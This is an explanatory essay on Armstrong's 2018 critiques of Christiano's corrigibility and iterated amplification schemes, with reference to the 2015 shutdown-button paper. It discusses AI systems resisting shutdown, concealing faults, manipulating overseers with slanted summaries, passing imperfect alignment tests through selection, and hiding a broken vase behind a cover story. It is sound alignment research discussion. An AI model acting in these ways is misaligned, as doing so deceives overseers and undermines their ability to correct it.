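# Stuart Armstrong's critiques of Paul Christiano's corrigibility and iterated amplification

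## What Christiano proposed and what prompted Armstrong's reply

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it and, preferably, to help them correct it. Iterated amplification is a scheme for building AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A person works with many copies of an AI, a new AI learns to imitate what they produce together, and the cycle repeats. In 2017 Paul Christiano combined the two ideas, hoping that corrigibility would keep such systems working in their users' interests through many rounds of training, without anyone first having to work out what humans value. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong published five short posts arguing that this approach does not avoid the problem of human values.

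Both men researched alignment, the problem of how to build AI that tries to do what people want. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then took up alignment research at OpenAI, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and had come to the subject earlier, when he and three others wrote the paper that set out corrigibility as a research problem.

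### The 2015 paper

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) will usually score higher if it is still maximising that function tomorrow. So it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it different ones. A corrigible agent must meet at least four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

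The paper's worked case is a shutdown button. The programmers give the agent one utility function for ordinary work and another that takes over once they press the button, and the second pays a fixed amount, c, for shutting down. The expected score of an action a is then

p(no press | a) × v(a) + p(press | a) × c,

where v(a) is what the action is worth if nobody presses the button. Suppose that honest work is worth 10 and leaves an even chance of a press, while concealing a fault lowers the value of the work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. If c is 0, honest work scores 5 and concealment 8.1, so the agent conceals. Raising c to 100 creates the opposite trouble. An action worth 9 that frightens the programmers into pressing the button nine times in ten now scores about 91, against 55 for honest work. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur in general when c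 is too low or too high. In this simple model the right setting is the most the agent could earn with the button left alone, here 10, which leaves it nothing to gain by steering the programmers either way.

Armstrong had developed a technique for keeping an agent indifferent in this way, but it did not settle the matter, and *Corrigibility* (2015) described even the shutdown problem as "wide-open". A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that researchers had since made little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible.

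### Christiano's broader sense

Christiano did not try to balance incentives. In his 2017 blog post *Corrigibility*, which shares the paper's title and opens with the warning "rambling", he uses the word "in the broadest possible sense". For him, a corrigible AI helps its user find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, make better decisions and clarify their preferences, and acquire resources and remain in effective control of them. It also helps ensure that the user's AI systems keep doing all this. Respecting an off-switch is a small part of this. Helping someone clarify their preferences is a much larger task, and it is hard to see how an AI could do it without influencing them.

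Christiano made two claims. The first is that a benign act-based agent will be robustly corrigible if its overseer wants it to be. The overseer is the person whose judgements train and direct the AI. An act-based agent chooses each action by the overseer's short-term preferences about that action, and it is benign if it does in fact optimise for those preferences. Most overseers want a machine to stop when they press the off button, so the agent stops, just as it follows their preferences about any other action. If the overseer is unhappy on average with how corrigible the agent is, the agent must have misread the overseer's preferences, since it is built to follow them.

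The argument then depends on how easily an AI misreads preferences of this kind, and Christiano thought them among the easier ones to get right. His example is an AI that predicts how a person would answer "how happy would you be if I did a?" before doing a. Such an AI can predict that people dislike being lied to without accurately modeling everything else they care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, had suggested that this looks easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively a fairly easy prediction compared with devising a strategically deceptive plan, and that smarter systems should get it wrong less often. He set aside whether the predictor stays reliable on inputs unlike its training data, a problem for which he looked to adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the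 system fail). His reply is reasonable for flat lies, but it less obviously covers gentler kinds of influence, where the overseer may have no settled view to predict.

The second claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible and better aligned over time. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists or gets worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly and is wrong about various details, it knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. It therefore has a reason to uncover its own errors, whether by asking questions or by designing a successor that understands the overseer better.

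Many different starting points lead in the same direction, provided each is close enough to contain that one preference. Christiano calls this range a basin of attraction. He pictures AI systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does not matter much, instead of along a balance beam. He concludes that designers do not have to get alignment exactly right and then preserve it.

Christiano acknowledged that this was informal. He wrote that some small changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin, and that the designer's task is to make those changes unlikely. He thought there was about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters to the analysis of AI systems. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check, because he feared that behaviour learned from examples would turn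 strange at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano expected AI systems to learn corrigibility from humans supervising their reasoning step by step, and granted that anything learned this way can fail where learning fails.

The argument is attractive because the AI needs to know only that the overseer wants it to have a better picture of them, which is far simpler than knowing what the overseer values. But the argument assumes that there is something definite for that picture to get closer to.

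### One round of amplification

The basin matters so much to Christiano because his training scheme has many steps at which something could go slightly wrong. Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) describes the scheme in compact notation. It starts with a human, H, and a simple AI, A[0], which we can take to answer small questions roughly as H would.

Say a client wants to know which of three flats to rent. H hands each lease to a different copy of A[0] and asks for the awkward clauses. Other copies add up the running costs or compare the journeys to work. H reads the answers, weighs them and makes a recommendation. This joint system is Amplify(H, A[0]), and it gives better advice than A[0] could, though it is slower and costs more to run. After a large number of such cases, training produces a new AI, A[1], that goes straight from the client's question to the kind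 of recommendation H and the copies would have reached. That second step is distillation. In the following round H works with copies of A[1], each of which can now compare flats unaided, and takes on a bigger question, perhaps whether the client should move to another city at all. The general rule is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

with H taking part in every round. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned on a similar pattern: it searched a small part of the tree of possible moves, trained a network to guess the outcome of the search, and used the improved network to search further.

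Nobody had run the scheme on anything like renting a flat, so the 2018 dispute was about what it would do if someone built it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, published in October 2018 after the last of Armstrong's posts, reported experiments only on "simple toy algorithmic domains".

Suppose that A[1] comes out of training with a slight bias toward cheap flats. H relies on its comparisons in the second round, A[2] learns to imitate advice based on them, and by the tenth round the bias may have spread to matters unrelated to rent. Christiano accepted that such value drift may well happen as the compound systems grow more powerful. But he argued that a corrigible A[1] still tries to help H notice and manage the bias, as does each of its successors, unless the drift becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. The main danger is then a discrete failure,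 a round in which corrigibility breaks, rather than a slow accumulation of small errors. One can hope to rule out such failures with an argument like a proof by induction, by showing that the first system is corrigible and that each round of training keeps it so. Christiano remarked that he had earlier argued for preserving "benignity" from round to round, and should have argued for preserving corrigibility instead.

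### Armstrong's premise

Armstrong had no real objection to distillation and thought its success was more an empirical question than a theoretical one. He was worried about H, and asked readers to picture a late round in which H and many copies of a very capable A[N] work on something of immense impact, such as a long-term policy. H cannot follow the details and has to depend on the copies to summarise information and predict results. Armstrong also wrote that human preferences are "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable".

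Underdefined preferences don't determine what to do in some situations. H may endorse friendship and love without specifying them in much detail; the process then fills the gaps more or less at random, and the world might end up with an empty ritual in their place. When preferences contradict one another, H will settle the conflict by choosing on no particular principle. Armstrong's example is a religious fanatic who chooses not to endorse doubt, so the system no longer pursues a whole part of human value. H can also be manipulated, because the copies that write H's summaries can push H towards any decision by how they phrase them. They can do this without lying, by selecting which truths to report, and without conspiring, if they all share a bias.

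The combination is worse than any of these defects alone. If H's preferences were complete and consistent, one could at least check H's answer against them. Where they are incomplete or inconsistent, whoever frames the choice can determine the answer, and there may be no fact to show that anything went wrong. Armstrong's cases do depend on high stakes and irreversible choices, though, and many choices are not like that. For example, someone who picks one of three flats because of a slanted summary can move out again.

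The post left out corrigibility altogether, as Wei Dai pointed out in the comments. Wei Dai wrote that each A[n] is supposed to try to be helpful and keep the user in control, and that this may be easier to learn than values and more forgiving of errors. Wei Dai added that the advantage "may well be a mirage", and that the scheme depends on H trying to be corrigible, so a fanatic in H's place would indeed ruin it. Armstrong replied that he doubted the strong form of corrigibility, partly because he had repeatedly failed to get it to work, and promised something more formal. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) credits Wei Dai's remark as the prompt and applies the same premise about human preferences to an AI that is meant to be corrigible.

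### The contest

Christiano had meanwhile asked for this sort of attack. His *Prize for probable problems*, posted in March 2018, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was "doomed", with entries due by 20 April. He wanted either a tight argument or one that "plays both sides" by identifying a problem, exploring the plausible responses, and showing that the natural repairs systematically fail. He already knew of many possible problems and did not want a longer list. He welcomed strange assumptions and hostile scenarios because he hoped for a method that would work under very pessimistic conditions.

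He also named obstacles he thought might be fatal. Some parts of human thinking might be too big for an AI to learn safely from a person but impossible to break into safe pieces. Corrigibility might turn out to be incoherent or too hard to learn, or amplification might fail to preserve it. Christiano said in the comments that proof of a constant overhead, even one equal to the resources needed for the unaligned AI, would by itself qualify for the prize.

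Armstrong entered both of his posts but did not win a prize. Christiano gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A commenter named eric_langlois received $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, the hope that a system becomes harder to corrupt if each agent inside it sees only a little of the input. Langlois observed that even very simple agents can probably carry out any computation by passing messages, so an attacker who cannot corrupt any individual agent might still get the whole system to run a hostile program. The remaining $2,000 went to William_S for a clear explanation of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

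The result is weak evidence about the merit of Armstrong's case, because Christiano judged the entries himself, or reserved the right to, and did not promise to be fair or to make a defensible decision. His reply to a different entrant, who had argued that humans do not really have values, is better evidence of why the premise did not persuade him. Christiano wrote that his scheme has no "explicit dependence" on human values, so it seemed to him unusually robust to people not having any, though more exposed to certain other problems. Armstrong published his first post on 27 March 2018 and *The limits of corrigibility* on 10 April, followed by three more posts on 28 August, 10 September and 11 September.

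## Whether alignment survives each round of amplification

Christiano hoped to show that the first AI is corrigible and that every round of training preserves its corrigibility. This argument needs a property that a stronger system can inherit from a weaker one. Armstrong's main complaint in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* was that alignment, in the ordinary sense of acting in people's interests, can't be inherited this way.

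### Safe at one level of power

A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive. If it gains that power, its good record of sorting mail is weak evidence that it will stay aligned, since it could now keep spam out of the inbox by cutting off every suspect correspondent. Armstrong thought that nearly every claim of alignment depends on a similar condition about what the AI is for and what it can do. His only exception was a hypothetical AI that would be friendly in almost all circumstances. He thought the condition also applies to people, who will act against their own interests in many situations.

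In his notation, T[n] is the set of tasks that A[n] will attempt. P[n] is the set of policies, or courses of action, that it can choose among, and serves as a rough measure of its power. Armstrong agreed that designers could probably find a process with this guarantee:

whenever A[n] is aligned on the tasks T[n] with the policies P[n], its successor A[n+1] will be aligned on those same tasks with those same policies.

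But people build A[n+1] to take on the larger tasks T[n+1] with the wider options P[n+1], and the guarantee covers neither. An AI that compares leases faultlessly may still give bad advice on whether the client should change cities, especially once it can also write to landlords and employers for the client.

A commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts gave a numerical example in which an AI is indifferent to how much energy it uses, starts at one watt, and uses ten times as much after each round of improvement. For several rounds nobody has reason to care. After ten rounds it draws 10 gigawatts, and after nineteen it would need more power than reaches the Earth as sunlight. The AI's attitude to energy never changes, and it would have passed any test of its behaviour in the early rounds.

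Christiano accepted part of this. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, a reader objected that strong AI is itself an extreme situation, so nobody can test whether even the first round preserves good behaviour there. Christiano replied that an AI will obviously fall back on habits from its training when it meets something unusual, and that he mainly wanted it to remain corrigible. This requires corrigibility to make sense and be easy enough to learn, which he thought probable. It also requires training to prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs, which he was less confident about.

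Armstrong's other difficulty concerns tasks that look harmless in isolation. Whether an AI should kill a pigeon depends on whether the pigeon is a common one in a city with too many of them or the last male passenger pigeon. A copy of A[n] assigned only to drive a virtuous person to an important meeting may have to decide whether to run over a pigeon on the way. The scheme divides work into small jobs so that only the top level has to consider the full context. If H sends that context to every copy, the division of labour is lost. If H instead writes instructions that settle every trade-off in advance, H has already done the work of specifying a friendly AI for anything complicated. Armstrong's dilemma leaves out the possibility that a copy could stop and ask, but the copy would first have to know that a pigeon might be worth asking about.

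### How the copies could come to steer H

Copies could steer H with true but slanted summaries. Armstrong also suggested that there may be no neutral summary, because every way of presenting the facts might change what H prefers. He considered having the systems from late rounds pursue only modest goals, such as building infrastructure for later use. But H would have to rely on the same copies to find out whether a plan had serious side effects.

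He also described how manipulation could arise even if no AI initially intends it. H asks many copies for a plan, giving each different information or a different random seed, and stops the rest as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to reach acceptable plans as quickly as possible. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds, by A[n+4], the AIs would be extremely good at manipulating H, who would have only corrupted tools for detecting it.

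As an invented example, if one plan in twenty owes its appeal to clever presentation, H is three times as likely to accept such a plan as an honest one, and each new AI reproduces the mixture H accepted, then the share of cleverly presented plans rises from 5% to about 14% after one round and 81% after four. This assumes that H never notices and that nothing else counteracts the increase. Armstrong doubted that noticing would help much, because an H who screens for corrupted copies favours whichever copies look uncorrupted, and a corrupt copy may find it easier than an honest one to seem "more saintly than the saints". He raised the same objection to formal tests for preserved alignment, because repeated selection with an imperfect test produces AIs that are good at passing it.

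AlphaZero, which Christiano offered as a precedent, doesn't have this problem. A commenter on the prize post pointed out that in AlphaZero, a fixed calculation of who has won plays the role of H. The calculation uses the whole board, doesn't depend on advice from the program and cannot be wrong. The commenter proposed letting the program influence its own judge to see whether training became unstable. That seems a fair test of Armstrong's worry, and AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about a scheme in which the judge is a person reading summaries.

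H can also cause alignment to fail. Armstrong imagined himself as H in an early round, satisfied with his own decisions but distrustful of whoever would be H later, when the AIs were far more powerful. He might then use his copies to work out how to deceive those later people for their own good, and test the methods on himself. Distillation would then produce a goal-directed, manipulative A[n+1], despite H's good intentions.

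Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, suggests a partial defence. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's scheme, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), would ever produce very powerful AI, but keeps Christiano's idea of an AI guided by its supervisor's approval and follows the researcher Abram Demski on how it should work. An AI that tries to get a high rating from a person can do so by deceiving them. If the AI instead judges each plan by what the supervisor would think of it now, a plan to brainwash the supervisor scores badly, because the supervisor has not yet been brainwashed. Byrnes compares this to someone who admires an honest friend and would be ashamed to win the friend's good opinion by a trick.

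No supervisor could review the billions of plans involved, so the AI would need a learned stand-in. Byrnes acknowledges that the stand-in may judge differently from the real person and will have trouble with plans the person could not understand. The proposal would help against copies that set out to manipulate H, but it does less against the selection Armstrong described, where persuasive wording spreads because H keeps accepting it. In that case, the earlier H may have no manipulative plan to reject.

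Armstrong granted that both of his stories, the hasty H and the distrustful H, could be "easily patched". But he objected to relying on patches, because fixing every fault a designer finds does not show that none remain. He was moderately hopeful that someone would find a principled way to keep manipulative agents from forming inside the system, but far more worried about extracting human preferences correctly.

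### The use Armstrong would accept

The post's last objection is that amplification becomes redundant once researchers solve the problems it depends on. If they knew how to identify what humans value, they could program a friendly AI with that knowledge directly. Armstrong rightly called this his "weakest and least certain point", because a partial solution might be too little for a friendly AI but enough to make some form of amplification safe. He also allowed that work on the two problems could converge.

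Armstrong also described a limited use of the scheme that he would accept. Amplify(H, A[10]), a person working with copies from the tenth round, might be better than any unaided person at working out how to extract human preferences. Designers could keep such a system safe with methods that would fail at higher levels, stop there, and use it to solve the problem of values. He wrote that his post would have been very different if he had thought people saw the scheme this way.

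A commenter who had spent a few months working with Ought, an organisation testing whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small ones, replied that this was one of the main uses its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had in mind. The commenter thought it "quite fair" to say that the scheme does not guarantee alignment, but thought Armstrong had overlooked an advantage. Amplification divides work into many tasks that a person can understand, so people could inspect a system as it became powerful and find out how a problem had arisen. They might even confine the moral questions to a few tasks and test those very thoroughly. The commenter admitted that distillation makes this messier, since the new AI no longer works through the separate steps.

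Inspection should catch a copy that lies or miscalculates. It is less suited to the bias Armstrong feared, where fifty summaries are each accurate but slanted slightly in the same direction. Wei Dai addressed that worry more directly by observing that Ajeya Cotra's article, Armstrong's main source on the scheme, does not mention Christiano's idea of corrigibility. Corrigible copies would try to point out the slant to H. But Wei Dai soon found a reason to doubt that corrigibility would survive the division into small tasks.

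### Splitting a task into small pieces

*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which Wei Dai published on 1 April 2018, five days after Armstrong's post, won Christiano's top prize. Christiano wanted each human worker in the system to see only a small input, partly for security and partly because late tasks would be too big for a person to take in. Wei Dai compared the effect to splitting up a translation. Good translators cannot explain most of what they know, and they use it only when they see a whole sentence in context. If different people each get a fragment of the sentence, much of that knowledge is never used.

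Helping someone may also be hard to split into small tasks. As Wei Dai tried to describe it, helping involves forming a picture of the user, working out what the request means, and balancing it against the user's values and, above all, the user's continued control. People do most of this without being able to say how. A worker who sees only a fragment would therefore tend to read requests too literally and often miss that a phrase was ambiguous. Christiano had already accepted that the system would lose some abilities when tasks were broken up, and hoped it could recover them from outside, for instance by consulting people. Wei Dai replied that this has the same problem, because large questions might corrupt the person consulted and small ones would not draw out what that person knows.

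In the discussion that followed, Christiano separated what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank undetectably because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano counted this as a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would have been incorrigible if it had hidden the hack to avoid correction, or had cut back on the usual ways of keeping people informed. He thought a competent system could probably avoid the bank error, and that an error of that size would not push the AI out of the basin of attraction.

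Part of the disagreement between Armstrong and Christiano is over the meaning of "aligned". Armstrong called an AI aligned if it acts in people's interests on the tasks it has, while Christiano used the word for an AI that is trying to do what people want, even if it makes a terrible mistake.

Christiano also suggested that for corrigibility to survive the division, each small question has to include the concern for correction. A worker should ask a copy for the fastest way to make the user some toast corrigibly, or for the pros and cons along with the method, rather than just for the fastest way. Likewise, the worker should ask what to do given that these values are only the best guess so far, because the answer can then include checking with the user. If the question is only "what behaviour is best according to these values?", the answer will treat the guess as final. Christiano thought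 this approach looked feasible but was not sure that it could work throughout the whole system.

Wei Dai conceded that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a note to the top of the post. Christiano still called the post a reasonable objection, though not a decisive one. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would stay corrigible as the system grew and became more competent, including at modelling the user and noticing ambiguity. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was good at those things from the start. Early systems would therefore try to help users but understand them poorly, which leaves open how much damage they could do before they improved.

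A commenter called zhukeepa thought an AI might need a great deal of sophistication, because it has to recognise a high-impact decision before it knows to check with anyone, and it might lack the human concepts needed to do so. Christiano answered that it takes little sophistication to notice that a permanent binding agreement, for example, is a big deal, even if it takes a lot to tell which agreements are good. He expected subtle, well-meant catastrophes to be quite rare, and thought zhukeepa expected them to be common. The examples do not settle the disagreement, because Christiano's answer works for the binding agreement, which is conspicuous, but not for the pigeon example.

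The discussion also brought out a weakness in the case for inspection. One participant asked how anyone would find the faulty step behind a bad translation when the tree of subtasks grows exponentially. Workers who see only fragments cannot judge whether an intermediate result is sensible, as programmers can. Another participant suggested designing the tree so that people could trace a wrong output back through its inputs, but nobody had yet built such a tree on the scale in question.

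### The argument by induction

Christiano told Wei Dai that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that the argument for preserving alignment through amplification "isn't trivial". One remedy he mentioned was to use a stronger version of the property that each round passes on to the next.

Armstrong examined a stronger property of this kind in his post of 10 September 2018, after a discussion with Christiano. In his simplified picture, each AI A[n] checks its successor A[n+1], in a chain that starts with a human checking A[0]. Armstrong repeated that A[n] may behave well only because it lacks power or has not thought of certain policies. In that case good behaviour will not pass up the chain, even though it seems natural that a well-behaved AI could check that the next one is well behaved too. Christiano confirmed that he meant something more demanding. An aligned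 AI takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges a more capable AI's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to preserve it in the next AI, and so on indefinitely.

Armstrong agreed that an induction on this definition is valid, but he found the definition much less intuitive. It makes nearly everything depend on the first step, where the humans have to make sure that A[0] behaves well, that it will correctly judge an AI more powerful than itself, and that this AI will do the same for the one above it. A commenter argued that there was no sound starting point, because H is in effect A[-1] and H's parents are A[-2].

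For any definition of alignment that one might use at the start, Armstrong expected one of four outcomes:

- The property does not carry over from each AI to the next.
- It carries over, but only because it already contains everything a friendly AI would need to know about human values, so the induction achieves nothing.
- It carries over and the induction does some work, but the property is too narrow to make an AI friendly. A rule never to copy itself to another computer might be like this.
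- It carries over and the result is friendly, but only one or two rounds were needed.

He thought the last of these was the least likely. When a commenter asked what it would look like, he described building a few levels of higher intelligence, under physical or motivational constraints, to solve a handful of specific problems that stand in the way of a friendly AI. This is close to the limited use of amplification he had accepted in March.

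Armstrong's list of four outcomes omits the one Christiano hoped for, in which a property makes the AI friendly but needs many rounds to do it. A commenter argued that Armstrong's pessimism fits AIs that each maximise some simple utility function, and that the early AIs in the scheme need not do that. One of them could want to help humans, know that it doesn't know how, ask for feedback, and defer to people where appropriate. The AIs might stay like this for many rounds before any of them understood human values well enough to act on them directly. Armstrong presented his four outcomes as intuitions that further research might correct. But the commenter assumed that the willingness to defer would survive while everything else about the AI changed, and gave no separate reason to expect this.

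Another commenter supposed that each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving alignment. The chance that alignment survives n rounds is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 rounds and 37% for 1,000. The commenter added that smaller steps make it easier for each AI to judge the next, but require more steps, any of which can fail.

The calculation treats every failure as permanent, which Christiano denied. Suppose that one round in a thousand introduces a fault, and that each later round has a 90% chance of repairing it. The chance that the AI is faulty at any given time is then only about 0.1%, however long the process runs. The main danger is faults that also disable repair. If one fault in a hundred does this, the chance of at least one such fault in 1,000 rounds is about 1%, but if half of them do, it is 39%.

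Armstrong's account of selection suggests that the proportion could be high, because H has to look for a fault with the help of copies that share it. Christiano expected it to be low, and explained why when another entrant in his contest raised a similar worry about accumulating errors. He wrote that an AI can guess wrong about what people want, as long as it keeps treating the guess as provisional and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess were wrong. He was optimistic that an AI could learn never to break that rule, but added that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility*, he agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

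## Avoiding manipulation without first knowing human values

The argument by induction assumes that an AI can be corrigible before it knows what people value. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argued that a powerful AI cannot. He used "strong corrigibility" to mean corrigibility that still holds when an AI makes powerful, long-term decisions. He claimed that, outside a few simple examples, nobody can achieve it without working out human values, and that the problem gets worse as the decisions become more powerful and their effects last longer.

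### The valet and the billionaire

An ageing billionaire is writing a will to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides. He won't have time to see every picture, so the valet could influence the decision by putting a few good or bad photos of one grandnephew on top. That is plainly manipulation. The valet would do better to choose a representative cross-section, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on and choose photos relevant to that.

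Armstrong then supposes that the billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him and, if not, whether the valet should still choose photos with flattery in mind. The valet might instead be able to get this admission only through a conversation that most people would call manipulative. Armstrong also asks which version of the billionaire should be in control if his mind is failing.

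In all of these variants, the billionaire has preferences about his grandnephews, even if he hides some of them. In Armstrong's next case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks the valet to teach him and then help him choose. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. He could also get the billionaire to focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, emphasise or downplay the billionaire's own community, or stress health, animals or economic development. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's undeveloped values and his meta-preferences, which are his preferences about how those values should develop.

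An invented example shows why this is harder than the case of the will. Suppose one charity scores 9 for thrift and 4 for results, and another scores 5 and 7. If the billionaire gives thrift a weight of w and results a weight of 1 − w, the first charity's total is 4 + 5w and the second's is 7 − 2w, so he will choose the first if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If he had a definite weight in mind, a valet could try to discover it. But if his vague ideas are compatible with any weight from 0.2 to 0.8, he has no settled preference between the two charities, and an afternoon of lessons on administrative costs could give him one.

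### From methods to outcomes

Armstrong's argument from these cases has four steps:

1. Nobody can write a complete list of forbidden methods. An AI could plausibly learn from examples not to trick, threaten or emotionally abuse people. But if it can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, it can get the same result without using those methods.
2. A definition of corrigibility therefore has to refer to outcomes. It has to compare what the AI has led a person to do, believe or value with some idealised version of what that should have been.
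3. To make this comparison, the AI has to work out what the person really values.
4. Once the AI knows that, corrigibility adds little. If the billionaire's true values are R, being corrigible amounts to respecting R and not leading him away from it. The designers could simply have the AI maximise R.

Armstrong concluded that making an AI strongly corrigible over the long term is part of value learning, the task of working out what humans value so that an AI can act on it.

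The claim about lists depends on the AI being extraordinarily persuasive. If an AI is only somewhat more persuasive than a good salesman, a ban on lies and threats would remove many of its best methods. But the claim is convincing for the powerful systems Armstrong had in mind. Christiano didn't have much confidence in lists either, and wrote in 2022 that he was unsure what anyone would do with a long list of corrigible behaviours such as shutting down when asked.

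Formal definitions can avoid the difficulty by covering less. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer. It formally defines a variant called shutdown instructability and shows that this variant implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. That is useful for an AI that has to respond properly to an instruction to stop. But the valet needs to know which lessons about charity would be inappropriate, and the general description of corrigibility doesn't specify which.

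### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Christiano rejected the step from judging an AI's methods to judging its outcomes, and wrote that one can instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve. It made no difference to him whether the conversation was pleasant. He said that if asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value X without his knowledge, he would say no.

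He proposed a test based on questioning. Suppose the valet secretly favours one nephew, and the billionaire asks him what he is trying to achieve with the photos. If the valet admits he wants to make that nephew look good, the billionaire can tell him to stop, and he will if he has merely misunderstood his job. If the valet claims to have picked the photos at random, the billionaire can ask how many pictures of each nephew the albums contain, or why none of them shows a certain Christmas. The valet then has to invent more lies and keep them consistent.

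Christiano argued that each of these lies is a more brazen failure of corrigibility than the one before, and takes more sophisticated effort in a clearly wrong direction. Asking enough questions should therefore distinguish an AI that is behaving corrigibly from one that is constructing "an elaborate web of lies". He was optimistic about a definition along these lines because it relies on a concrete test and draws a clear line between the two kinds of AI. He thought the definition could be reasonable even if people rarely carried out the test.

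He also mentioned asking how "some idealized deliberative process" would judge the AI's actions. This is closer to Armstrong's view than to the questioning test, because someone would have to specify the ideal process. Unlike Armstrong's definition, though, it judges what the AI did rather than where the person ended up.

Armstrong replied that this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he had two objections. One was that it is trivial to mislead a person with true answers, especially if manipulating the person helps the AI reach its goal. A scheming valet could truthfully say that he was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as his programming specified. Further questions might expose the evasion, which is why Christiano wanted a series of them. Armstrong had more hope of getting accurate answers from an AI than of solving the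 rest of the problem.

His other, stronger objection was that the test wouldn't help much when the AI has to determine the person's preferences, as in the charity case. A valet who sincerely believes that administrative costs are a good place to start can say so and answer every later question honestly and consistently. The billionaire will find no lies, yet the lesson may still decide where the money goes. Similarly, the copies in Armstrong's earlier post that learn persuasive wording only because H keeps accepting it might have no hidden aim for H to discover.

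### The same advice from different motives

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Armstrong was assuming that any useful safety property must concern the outcomes of an AI's actions. In Shah's view, corrigibility in Christiano's sense also concerns motives. Shah described it as wanting to help humans and having some knowledge of how to do it. The AI has to know, for example, that it can help people by letting them understand its true reasoning, and that it could be wrong about what they value.

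By this standard, almost any of the lessons about charity is corrigible if the AI has no ulterior motive. Shah's example was an AI that persuades the billionaire to focus on administrative costs. The AI is incorrigible if it does this to make charities easier for it to evaluate, but corrigible if it does this because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal. The billionaire could hear the same words and write the same cheque in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by the outcome. This is a good reason to doubt Armstrong's second step, since most people would object to the AI having the ulterior motive even if they were happy with the charity.

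Shah admitted that researchers had no good definition of an AI's motivation and no good way to test for bad motives. But he thought the problem was tractable and that people could train an AI to be corrigible with high confidence, though without proof.

But good motives don't remove the difficulty in the charity case. One well-meaning valet might notice that the billionaire is frugal, while another notices that stories about sick children move him. They would teach him different things, and he would come to value different things, but both valets would be corrigible by Shah's definition. Shah added that the AI would ideally mention all the approaches that might convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. That would give him more control if he has a view about how he wants to be persuaded and the AI's description of the approaches doesn't determine his choice.

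Armstrong and his critics are asking for different things. A definition based on motives could identify an AI that is working against its user, which is the danger that most concerned Christiano, but it can't ensure that the user's eventual values come more from the user than from the AI.

### A rough sense of being in control

In 2022 Christiano gave another reason for thinking that corrigibility doesn't need a precise definition. In his example, an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. It could tell you, or clean up the pieces without mentioning them. It could make a weak attempt to hide what happened, perhaps by putting something else in the vase's place. Or it could buy a nearly identical vase and invent an elaborate cover story. Your ratings would fall from the first option to the third, but the fourth would get the best rating because you wouldn't know that anything had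 gone wrong.

The behaviours that earn high ratings therefore fall into two groups, with badly rated behaviour between them. Christiano expected the same pattern whenever people ask an AI to keep them informed and in control. "In control" can stay vague, and he thought an ordinary human sense of it might be enough to get useful corrigibility from AI far more capable than people. The distinction is sharp because, when something goes slightly wrong, people try to find out what happened and take back control. He said that pointing to the many ways an AI could mess with someone, and asking how a definition could cover them all, does nothing to undermine this distinction. Armstrong's argument about lists is very close to that objection.

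Christiano presented this as an intuition and didn't think anyone could yet describe the two groups formally. Another participant asked whether the groups might be connected in more complicated situations, for instance once an AI can argue about philosophy. The charity case suggests that they might. When the valet hides a few photos, the billionaire may notice and object, which penalizes moderate dishonesty. But a slightly or even very one-sided lesson about charities may please him as much as a balanced one, so nothing he says as the lessons become more one-sided would tell the AI that it had gone too far.

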